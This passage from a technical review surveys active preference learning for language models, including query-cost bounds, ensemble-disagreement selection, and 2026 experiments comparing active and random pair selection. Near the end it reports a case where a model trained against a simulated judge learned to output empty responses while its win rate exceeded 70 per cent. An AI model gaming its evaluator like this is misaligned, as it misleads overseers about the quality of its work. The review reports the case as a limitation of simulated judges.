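and C·R²/β² times the square of that number of generated responses. For d = 5, R = 1, β = ε = 0.1 and C = 1,000, this is 2,500 pieces of feedback and about 600 billion responses. At one cent each, the responses would cost $6 billion. The algorithm is efficient in the sense that its cost is polynomial, but the bound doesn't describe a practical budget. The final policy is expensive as well, since each answer it gives takes on the order of C draws from the base model.

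Filtering samples from the base model has an advantage over changing the training objective. Foster and colleagues prove that an algorithm cannot be efficient in both feedback and computation if, like XPO, it requests feedback only on responses drawn from models of the form π_w. The proof assumes a version of the exponential time hypothesis, a standard conjecture about the difficulty of certain search problems. It constructs a problem where a model of this form nearly always gives a useless response unless w solves a hard logical puzzle.

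Coverage can also be much better for single tokens than for whole responses. Suppose the target always writes one particular 100-token answer, and the base model assigns each of its tokens a probability of 1/2 given the earlier ones. The whole answer then has probability 1/2¹⁰⁰, so C is about 10³⁰, but the ratio for any single token is only 2. Foster and colleagues give an algorithm that returns to promising partial responses and continues from them, and the number of samples it needs depends on the ratio per token. The algorithm requires features that determine how to continue well from every partial response, which is a stronger assumption than linear rewards for complete responses. The other factors in its bound are much worse than those for SpannerSampling.

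### Finding one response that passes a test

Sometimes the learner needs only a response that passes a test, not the best response. Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci (2026), in *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify*, study a learner that generates responses, sees a score for each that takes few resources to produce, and runs a resource-intensive check on those it selects. It stops at the first response that passes the check.

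If the learner knows how scores relate to passing, the best strategy is to check only responses that score above a threshold. Suppose generating and scoring a response takes 1 unit of effort and checking it takes 10. One response in ten scores high, and half of these pass. Only 1% of the rest pass. Checking only the high scorers takes an average of 1 + 10 × 0.1 = 2 units per response generated and finds a passing response with probability 0.05, so the expected effort to find one is 2 / 0.05 = 40 units. Checking every response takes an expected 186 units.

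Dughmi and colleagues' algorithm, ADAP, works without being given this relationship. It runs in rounds with growing budgets. In each round it generates new responses, then checks the highest-scoring of all those not yet checked. If a higher score never means a lower chance of passing, its expected cost is at most 154 times that of the best strategy with full knowledge. In tests on 27 competition mathematics problems, its mean cost was 1,819, about three times that of the best budget chosen in hindsight for each run. On 83 coding problems, the factor was about four.

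The mathematics set originally had 60 problems. Dughmi and colleagues removed 33, leaving 27, because none of 512 sampled solutions was correct. No rule for selecting among samples can help with such problems.

Without an assumption about the scores, the cost depends on a version of the star number. The centred star number s₀ is the largest number of points for which the class contains, for each point, a rule that labels it 1 and the others 0. It differs from the star number s only in requiring the reference rule to be "always 0". When each score either always passes or always fails, and a check costs at least as much as generating a response, Dughmi and colleagues prove that the best learner's worst-case cost exceeds the cost with full knowledge by a factor of order

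min{ s₀, cost of a check / cost of a response }.

For cut-offs, s₀ is 1, so the learner only needs to check the highest-scoring response. For intervals, s₀ is infinite, and the factor can be on the order of 1,000 if a check costs 1,000 times as much as a response.

Finding one good item can be much easier than learning the whole rule. Take an infinite set of points and a class with the rules "always 0", "always 1" and "1 everywhere except at one point". The star number s is infinite, because finding the exceptional point could require any number of labels. But s₀ is only 2, because if at least one point passes, then at least one of any two points does.

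These results are about absolute tests, such as running a program or checking a proof. If a person compares two failing responses, the learner can't infer from the answer that both fail, so it can't determine whether to stop. Comparing each response with a reference of known quality would approximate a pass/fail test, but with noise. A response that is better than the reference by 1 would still lose 27 per cent of the time.

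### Version spaces for neural networks

Almost all the guarantees for disagreement-based methods require knowing whether two functions that both fit the past answers would rank a pair differently. CAL tests this by trying to fit the data once with each possible answer, but the test is unreliable for neural networks because training may stop at a poor fit even when a good one exists. The learner would then treat the pair as settled and never ask about it, so it could not discover the mistake.

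Zhu describes known methods that compute the highest and lowest predictions in a confidence set by repeatedly fitting weighted data. These methods need on the order of log(1/ι) fits to get within ι of the right values if the set of functions is convex, and (1/ι²)·log(1/ι) otherwise. At ι = 0.05, ignoring constants, that is about 3 fits for a convex set and 1,200 for a non-convex one. Networks of a fixed size don't form a convex set, because the average of two networks usually isn't a network of the same size. The learner would therefore have to train a network about 1,200 times for each input, and the guarantee would still hold only if every training run found the best fit.

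The formal confidence set would not be useful even with unlimited computing power. A network with a billion weights of 16 bits each can represent up to 2^(16 billion) functions, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 11 billion. In Russo and Van Roy's formula for rewards between 0 and 1, β is then about 22 billion. Each observation adds at most 1 to the squared difference between two functions, so the set excludes no functions during the first 22 billion observations. Networks learn from far less data than this, so the number of functions they can represent is a poor measure of what they can learn, but justifying a smaller β would need a different proof.

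Practical methods replace the version space with something smaller, such as an ensemble of a few networks trained from different random starting points. The learner asks a question only when the networks disagree. The proofs rely on every skipped question having a known answer, which an ensemble can't guarantee, so how well it works is an empirical question. Suppose a tenth of all well-fitting functions rank a pair differently from the rest. Five functions drawn at random would still agree on that pair 59 per cent of the time, or 95 per cent if the share were one per cent. Networks in an ensemble also share their data, architecture and training method, so they may agree more often than random draws, including on wrong answers. Using an ensemble also loses AURORA's limit on the number of queries and its regret bound, since the last candidate action left under the ensemble may not be the best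 one.

Guarantees that don't depend on the version space still hold. If every pair has a known probability above zero of being queried, importance weighting still gives unbiased error estimates. A team can also set aside randomly chosen comparisons for testing. With 1,000 of them, the final model's measured error rate is within 4.3 percentage points of the true rate with 95 per cent probability, however the team chose the training data.

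Another approach is to freeze every layer of a network except the last and treat the frozen layers' output as features. The learned reward is then linear in these features, and the learner can compute √(zᵀΣ⁻¹z) exactly. Foster and colleagues note that their linear model covers this case, and cite some evidence that preference training of large networks behaves similarly. If the true reward is linear in the frozen features, all the guarantees for linear rewards hold, but they may not be much use. With 4,096 features, the width of the last layer in Llama 3 8B, and a gap of 0.1, APPO's d²/Δ² is already 1.7 billion comparisons.

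If the reward isn't linear in the frozen features, the learner can be certain about a comparison and still get it wrong. Suppose people care about tone, but the features record only accuracy and length. Two responses that differ only in tone have z = 0, so their uncertainty is zero and the learner never asks about them, although people may strongly prefer one. Training the earlier layers as well could add the missing feature, but it would change the features of every past comparison. The old Σ would no longer measure the learner's uncertainty, and pairs that it had settled could become uncertain again, so the proven limit on the number of questions would no longer apply.

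## Experiments with disagreement-based preference queries

A learner that trains a language model on comparisons can save labels by choosing the prompts, by choosing which two responses a person compares, or by drawing the responses from the current model as it improves, which is known as online collection. Online collection can save labels without any measure of uncertainty, so a study has to compare selected pairs with random pairs collected in the same way to measure the effect of selection alone.

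### Early results, 2017 to 2024

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano and colleagues (2017) had people compare short video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. The learner selected the pairs of clips on which an ensemble of reward models disagreed most. In some tasks, this did worse than selecting pairs at random.

Gleave and Irving (2022) tried the method on language models in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* and found that it did no better than random selection. The ensemble's disagreement was only weakly correlated with its errors. They suspected that the reward models were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained network.

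Several studies from 2024 had more success. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty measures, describes their methods. Melo and colleagues and Dwaracherla and colleagues trained ensembles of small networks on top of a single pretrained model. Das and colleagues applied the formula for linear rewards, √(zᵀΣ⁻¹z), to a model's final features. Muldrew and colleagues used the difference between the predicted rewards of the two responses, which doesn't measure how uncertain those predictions are. Ji and colleagues matched ordinary DPO with about half the comparisons, using a practical version of APPO. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) puts the gains in this literature at two to five times, on a narrower range of prompts than its own, and notes that Dwaracherla and colleagues improved the reward model but left the language model unchanged.

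### Disagreement about pairs in online training

The largest reported gain comes from Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who trained a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters on up to 200,000 prompts. They simulated human answers with a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices, sampling each answer from the Bradley–Terry probabilities. The learner processes prompts in batches of 64 and does the following for each prompt.

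1. Sample 16 responses from the current model, which gives 120 possible pairs.
2. For each pair, predict the probability that the first response wins, once with each of 100 small networks that share the same pretrained features.
3. Ask about the pair on which the 100 predictions vary most.

The learner updates both the reward model and the language model after each batch. With fewer than 20,000 answers, it reached the same win rate against the starting model that an offline baseline reached with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues do not report how much this result varies between runs.

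In one of their examples, the prompt asks whether a comment about water intake is positive or negative. The networks agreed most on the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing, and disagreed most on "positive" and "Neutral." Random selection would use some queries on pairs like the first, which disagreement-based selection avoids.

The tenfold gain reflects online learning as well as selection. The offline baseline draws all its responses from the starting model, trains the reward model on the preferences between them, and only then trains the language model. Asghari and colleagues also tested an online version that asks about two random responses out of the 16, which is the right comparison for judging selection. This version did much better than the offline baseline, partly because a small positive constant in the training signal stopped performance from collapsing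 partway through. Choosing pairs by disagreement improved the results further. Asghari and colleagues conclude that online learning and selection each bring enormous gains.

They also project a gain of 1,000 times at one million labels. To get this number, they fit the curve

win rate = 1 − 0.5·(n/a)^(−b)

to each method, where n is the number of labels, and extend both curves. For the gain to grow from 10 at 20,000 labels to 1,000 at a million, the exponent b has to be about 2.2 times as large for the selecting learner as for the baseline. If the ratio were 1.9, the projected gain would be about 340. The projection also assumes that the baseline's curve holds up to a billion labels, 5,000 times as many as in the experiment.

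How a learner generates its two responses also matters. *PILAF* (2025) proposes a sampling scheme for online DPO and reports that it yields higher rewards and less drift from the starting model than ordinary sampling or pairing the best and worst of several samples. Here too, a reward model supplied the labels.

### Large disagreements or large gaps

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) isolate the effect of how pairs are chosen by keeping the prompts and available responses fixed. They took about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and had 30 open models answer each one. An ensemble of 20 small networks predicted each response's reward and estimated the uncertainty of that prediction. A selection rule then picked two of the 30 responses for each prompt, and a language model judge, Qwen 3 235B, scored both from 1 to 5. Melikidze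 and colleagues used the resulting pairs to train an 8-billion-parameter language model by DPO and, separately, a reward model.

The table gives the average difference between the judge's scores for the two responses in a pair, and the improvement over the untrained starting model. For DPO, the improvement is in the average score over four benchmarks, which starts at 0.506. For the reward model, it is in the RewardBench 2 score, which starts at 0.290.

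| How the pair is chosen | Score difference | Gain after DPO | Gain of the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 1.0 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain answer (InfoMax) | 0.5 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Two responses likely to be best (DTS) | 0.3 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Likely best against likely worst (DRTS) | 2.8 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| Largest plausible difference (DeltaUCB) | 2.6 | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| A large and a small Qwen model, no judge (DeltaQwen) | 1.6 | 0.137 | 0.100 |

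InfoMax is the closest to a disagreement-based rule. It did worse than random selection after DPO and 0.019 better for the reward model, just under the 0.02 that Melikidze and colleagues treat as a real difference. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) is more positive about using uncertainty to choose queries, and reports that its own rule consistently improves reward-model accuracy over existing baselines.

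DRTS and DeltaUCB did much better with DPO. With 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons, they beat random selection with 60,000. But they look for pairs where one response is clearly better, and a disagreement-based learner would skip many of those because it can predict the answer. The best DPO result came from DeltaQwen, which uses no labels. It always pairs a response from a 32-billion-parameter model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model, and assumes that the larger model's response is better. Much of the gain after DPO therefore seems to come from training on pairs with a strong contrast, which doesn't require asking informative questions. Labels matter more for the reward model, where DeltaQwen was far worse than random selection.

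Melikidze and colleagues ran DRTS and DeltaUCB five more times each. The gains after DPO were 0.114 and 0.101, with a standard deviation of 0.006, so their advantage over random selection is much larger than the variation between runs. Much of this advantage comes from AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which a language model judges the answers. Without it, the gains are still 0.071 and 0.059, compared with 0.036 for random selection.

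For the reward model, the repeated runs gave gains of 0.277 ± 0.025 and 0.282 ± 0.011, about the same as random selection's 0.278. Tuning could explain part of the drop, though the settings may also have differed between the two sets of runs. Melikidze and colleagues tried 12 ensemble settings for each active rule and kept the one that scored best on the benchmark, while random selection has no ensemble to tune. Taking the best of 12 equally good settings raises a score by about 1.6 standard deviations on average, or 0.02 to 0.04 here, which would account for all of DRTS's lead in the table and about a third of DeltaUCB's.

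### Choosing prompts as well

In both of these studies, the learner asks one question about every prompt it reaches. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) follows Muldrew and colleagues in letting the learner choose the prompts too. The learner first keeps the prompts on which the current model's responses have the highest entropy, meaning that the model gives its own responses low probability. Among these, it asks about the pairs whose responses differ most in the reward that DPO assigns them. The baseline uses the same number of labels on pairs picked at random from the same kind of online samples.

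Oh and colleagues trained four models with between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters on harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions, with 10,000 examples for each task. The judges were three reward models and three versions of GPT-5. Across 27 combinations of task, judge and model, with three runs each, random selection had a higher average win rate than active selection in 17. With GPT-5 judges, random selection was ahead in all six combinations, by an average of 7.6 percentage points. The table shows five of the 27 combinations, including Gemma 2B with the Beaver judge, which had one of the largest gains for active selection.

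| Task | Judge | Model | Random, win rate (%) | Active, win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3 1.7B | 85.1 ± 1.2 | 66.4 ± 1.0 |
| Harmlessness | Skywork | Qwen3 1.7B | 60.9 ± 3.2 | 61.5 ± 1.7 |
| Harmlessness | Beaver | Gemma 2B | 54.9 ± 19.9 | 75.9 ± 20.2 |
| Helpfulness | Skywork | Llama 3.2 3B | 92.5 ± 2.7 | 72.0 ± 1.9 |
| General instructions | GPT-5 | Qwen2.5 7B | 54.7 ± 0.1 | 49.0 ± 0.9 |

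Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection may still make training more stable. With Gemma 2B and the Beaver judge, random selection lowered accuracy on standard benchmarks by 9.6 points on average, with a standard deviation of 15.9, while active selection left it unchanged. One collapsed run out of three would produce numbers like these. Over all 27 combinations, the same pattern appears six times with random selection and three times with active selection. If each case is a single failed run, random selection failed in 6 of 81 runs and active selection in 3 of 81, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

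This is good evidence against one rule, but it doesn't test ensemble disagreement. A large reward difference means that the model is confident about which response is better. The entropy measure has a different weakness. As Oh and colleagues define it, it is summed over the tokens of a response, so it favours prompts that invite long answers. A 200-token response averaging 0.5 per token scores 100, while a 20-token response averaging 2 per token scores only 40.

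The experiment also changes how both prompts and pairs are chosen, so it can't show whether either change would help alone. Asghari et al. and Melikidze et al. both leave the choice of prompts to future work.

### Why the results differ

Near-ties explain some of the failures, at least for DPO. In Melikidze and colleagues' experiments, the rules with the smallest score differences between paired responses had the lowest gains after DPO. DTS finds good responses, averaging 4.7 out of 5, but it then pairs two of them, and DPO trains the model to make one good response less likely than the other.

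Yet Asghari and colleagues also ask about uncertain pairs, and their results are good. One likely reason is that the questions mainly serve to improve the reward model. In their online method, each question leads to eight training examples for the language model. Two use the pair in the question, once in each order, and the other six match responses with high predicted rewards against responses with low ones. The language model therefore trains on some pairs with a strong contrast, even when the questions compare close responses. Plain DPO trains on the same pairs it asks about, so each pair has to serve both purposes.

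Outliers are another problem for uncertainty-based rules. InfoMax mostly chose responses from small, older models, which sometimes answer well but often fail. Its pairs scored 3.4 on average, compared with 4.0 for random pairs. The ensemble's uncertainty about these responses was justified, but learning to rank poor answers may do little to improve a model that rarely gives them.

How a study calculates uncertainty from ensemble predictions also matters. Suppose one network gives two responses rewards of 2 and 1, and another gives them 12 and 11. The networks disagree by 10 about each response, but they make the same prediction about the comparison. *RewardUQ* adds a penalty that keeps rewards centred on zero, because training on comparisons leaves such offsets free to vary. Melikidze and colleagues use a similar penalty, but InfoMax still computes the uncertainty of each response separately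 and then combines the two. Asghari and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring disagreement about the probability that one response wins.

*RewardUQ* compares four ways of estimating uncertainty, using three training datasets with 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons and models with up to 32 billion parameters. No method was best throughout, and the choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Ensembles of small networks did much better on top of a model that already predicted human preferences than on top of a general language model. The methods had similarly small calibration errors, so their predicted probabilities roughly matched how often each response won. A well-calibrated model may still not help choose which pairs to ask about. For example, a model that gives every pair a 70 per cent chance of being ranked correctly is perfectly calibrated if it is right 70 per cent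 of the time, but its estimates don't distinguish one pair from another. *RewardUQ* doesn't test active selection, so it doesn't show how much the choice of questions would improve with better estimates.

Oh and colleagues attribute their result to strong pretrained models, which may have little left to learn from well-chosen questions. Experiments on image classification partly support this explanation, since strong features left active learning less room to improve accuracy, but still some. In *The Role of Active Learning in Modern Machine Learning*, Werner, Schmidt-Thieme and Yalavarthi (2025) trained a small image network on three datasets, with budgets of 10,000 to 30,000 labels and 20 runs per experiment. Active learning improved average accuracy by 1 to 4 per cent over random selection, while pretraining and artificially altered copies of the images improved it by up to 60 per cent.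 When they combined active learning with the best of these techniques, some uncertainty-based rules still beat random selection by a small but statistically significant margin.

A small gain in accuracy can correspond to a large saving in labels. If doubling the labels from 10,000 to 20,000 raises accuracy from 80 to 82 per cent, a learner that reaches 82 per cent with only 10,000 labels has improved accuracy by just 2.5 per cent in relative terms but halved the labels needed. The result of Werner and colleagues therefore cannot be compared directly with the tenfold saving of Asghari and colleagues.

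Studies of active learning outside preference learning also disagree. In *Survey of Active Learning Hyperparameters*, Gonsior, Rieß and colleagues (2025) cite one comparison in which random selection beat most active strategies in 89 per cent of experiments, and others in which uncertainty-based rules did best. They argue that the studies differ in so many settings that any agreement between them would be a coincidence. The three preference studies from 2026 differ in the source of the responses, the selection rule, the training method and the judge, so their results are also hard to compare directly.

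The source of the responses may explain why choosing large differences worked for Melikidze and colleagues but not for Oh and colleagues. Melikidze and colleagues could choose among responses from 30 models of very different quality, while Oh and colleagues could choose only among samples from a single model. When Melikidze and colleagues kept only the 15 largest models, the gain from DRTS fell substantially, but when they kept the five largest and the five smallest, it stayed close to the gain with all 30.

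All three studies used simulated judges, which may be wrong in ways that people are not. Melikidze and colleagues' judge agreed with human choices 62.7 per cent of the time on AlpacaEval data. In one of Oh and colleagues' experiments with the Beaver judge, the model learned to give empty responses. After 500 steps, all 16 test responses they examined were empty, yet the win rate had risen above 70 per cent. When a query rule reaches a high score with fewer labels from a simulated judge, the model may only be learning the judge's mistakes faster.

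Simulated answers can also make selection look easier than it would be with people. Asghari and colleagues simulate answers from a single reward function, exactly following the Bradley–Terry model that their learner also fits. With human raters, an ensemble could disagree about a pair because the raters want different things, and more answers would not resolve that disagreement.

### What selection costs

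In Oh and colleagues' experiments, one cycle of choosing pairs, getting answers and updating the model took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 seconds with random selection. At an assumed processor price of $4 per hour, the extra 172 seconds cost 19 cents, or 0.3 cents per comparison if a cycle covers a batch of 64, as the training settings suggest. A team that pays people $1 per comparison would recover this cost by saving one comparison in 300, but active selection didn't save any in these experiments.

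With an automatic judge, Melikidze and colleagues estimate that generating 30 responses to each of the 60,000 prompts takes 600 processor hours, judging all of them takes another 600, and the selection itself takes 32. In practice, the judge would have to score only two responses per prompt. The table compares 10,000 actively chosen pairs with 60,000 random ones, which need only two responses per prompt. It assumes that every response takes equally long to generate and judge.

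| | 10,000 chosen pairs | 60,000 random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Generating responses | 99 hours | 40 hours |
| Judging | 7 hours | 40 hours |
| Selection | 5 hours | none |
| Total | 111 hours | 80 hours |

Active selection takes more computing time here, although it needs only a sixth of the labels. With human raters, no computing time is spent on judging, and active selection needs 64 more hours of computing than random selection. At $1 per comparison and $4 per hour of computing, it would save about $50,000 in labels for roughly $260 of extra computing. Generating responses from ten well-chosen models instead of 30 would reduce the computing cost.

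The method of Asghari and colleagues generates many more responses per label than their baseline, but it needs far fewer labels. According to their description of online training, it samples 16 responses to choose each question and another 16 to update the language model, or 640,000 responses for 20,000 labels. The offline baseline samples about two for each purpose, or 800,000 responses for 200,000 labels. The small networks used to measure uncertainty add less than 5 per cent to the model's parameters. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, use even less computation by measuring uncertainty over only the roughly 512 parameters in the last layer of a trained reward model.

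A count of new labels can miss labels used earlier to train the selector. The ensemble of Melikidze and colleagues is built on Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model that, according to *RewardUQ*, had already been trained on about 26 million preference pairs. For common kinds of prompts, anyone can use that model without collecting those labels again. In a specialised field with no such reward model, the selector would start with much poorer estimates and could reduce the number of new labels by less.

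Active selection also takes time, because the learner needs the answers to one batch before it can choose the next. Asghari and colleagues use batches of 64, so 20,000 comparisons take about 312 rounds. Simulated answers are immediate, but if human raters needed an hour for each batch, the 312 rounds would take 13 days of round-the-clock work. With random pairs from a fixed model, all the raters could work at the same time.
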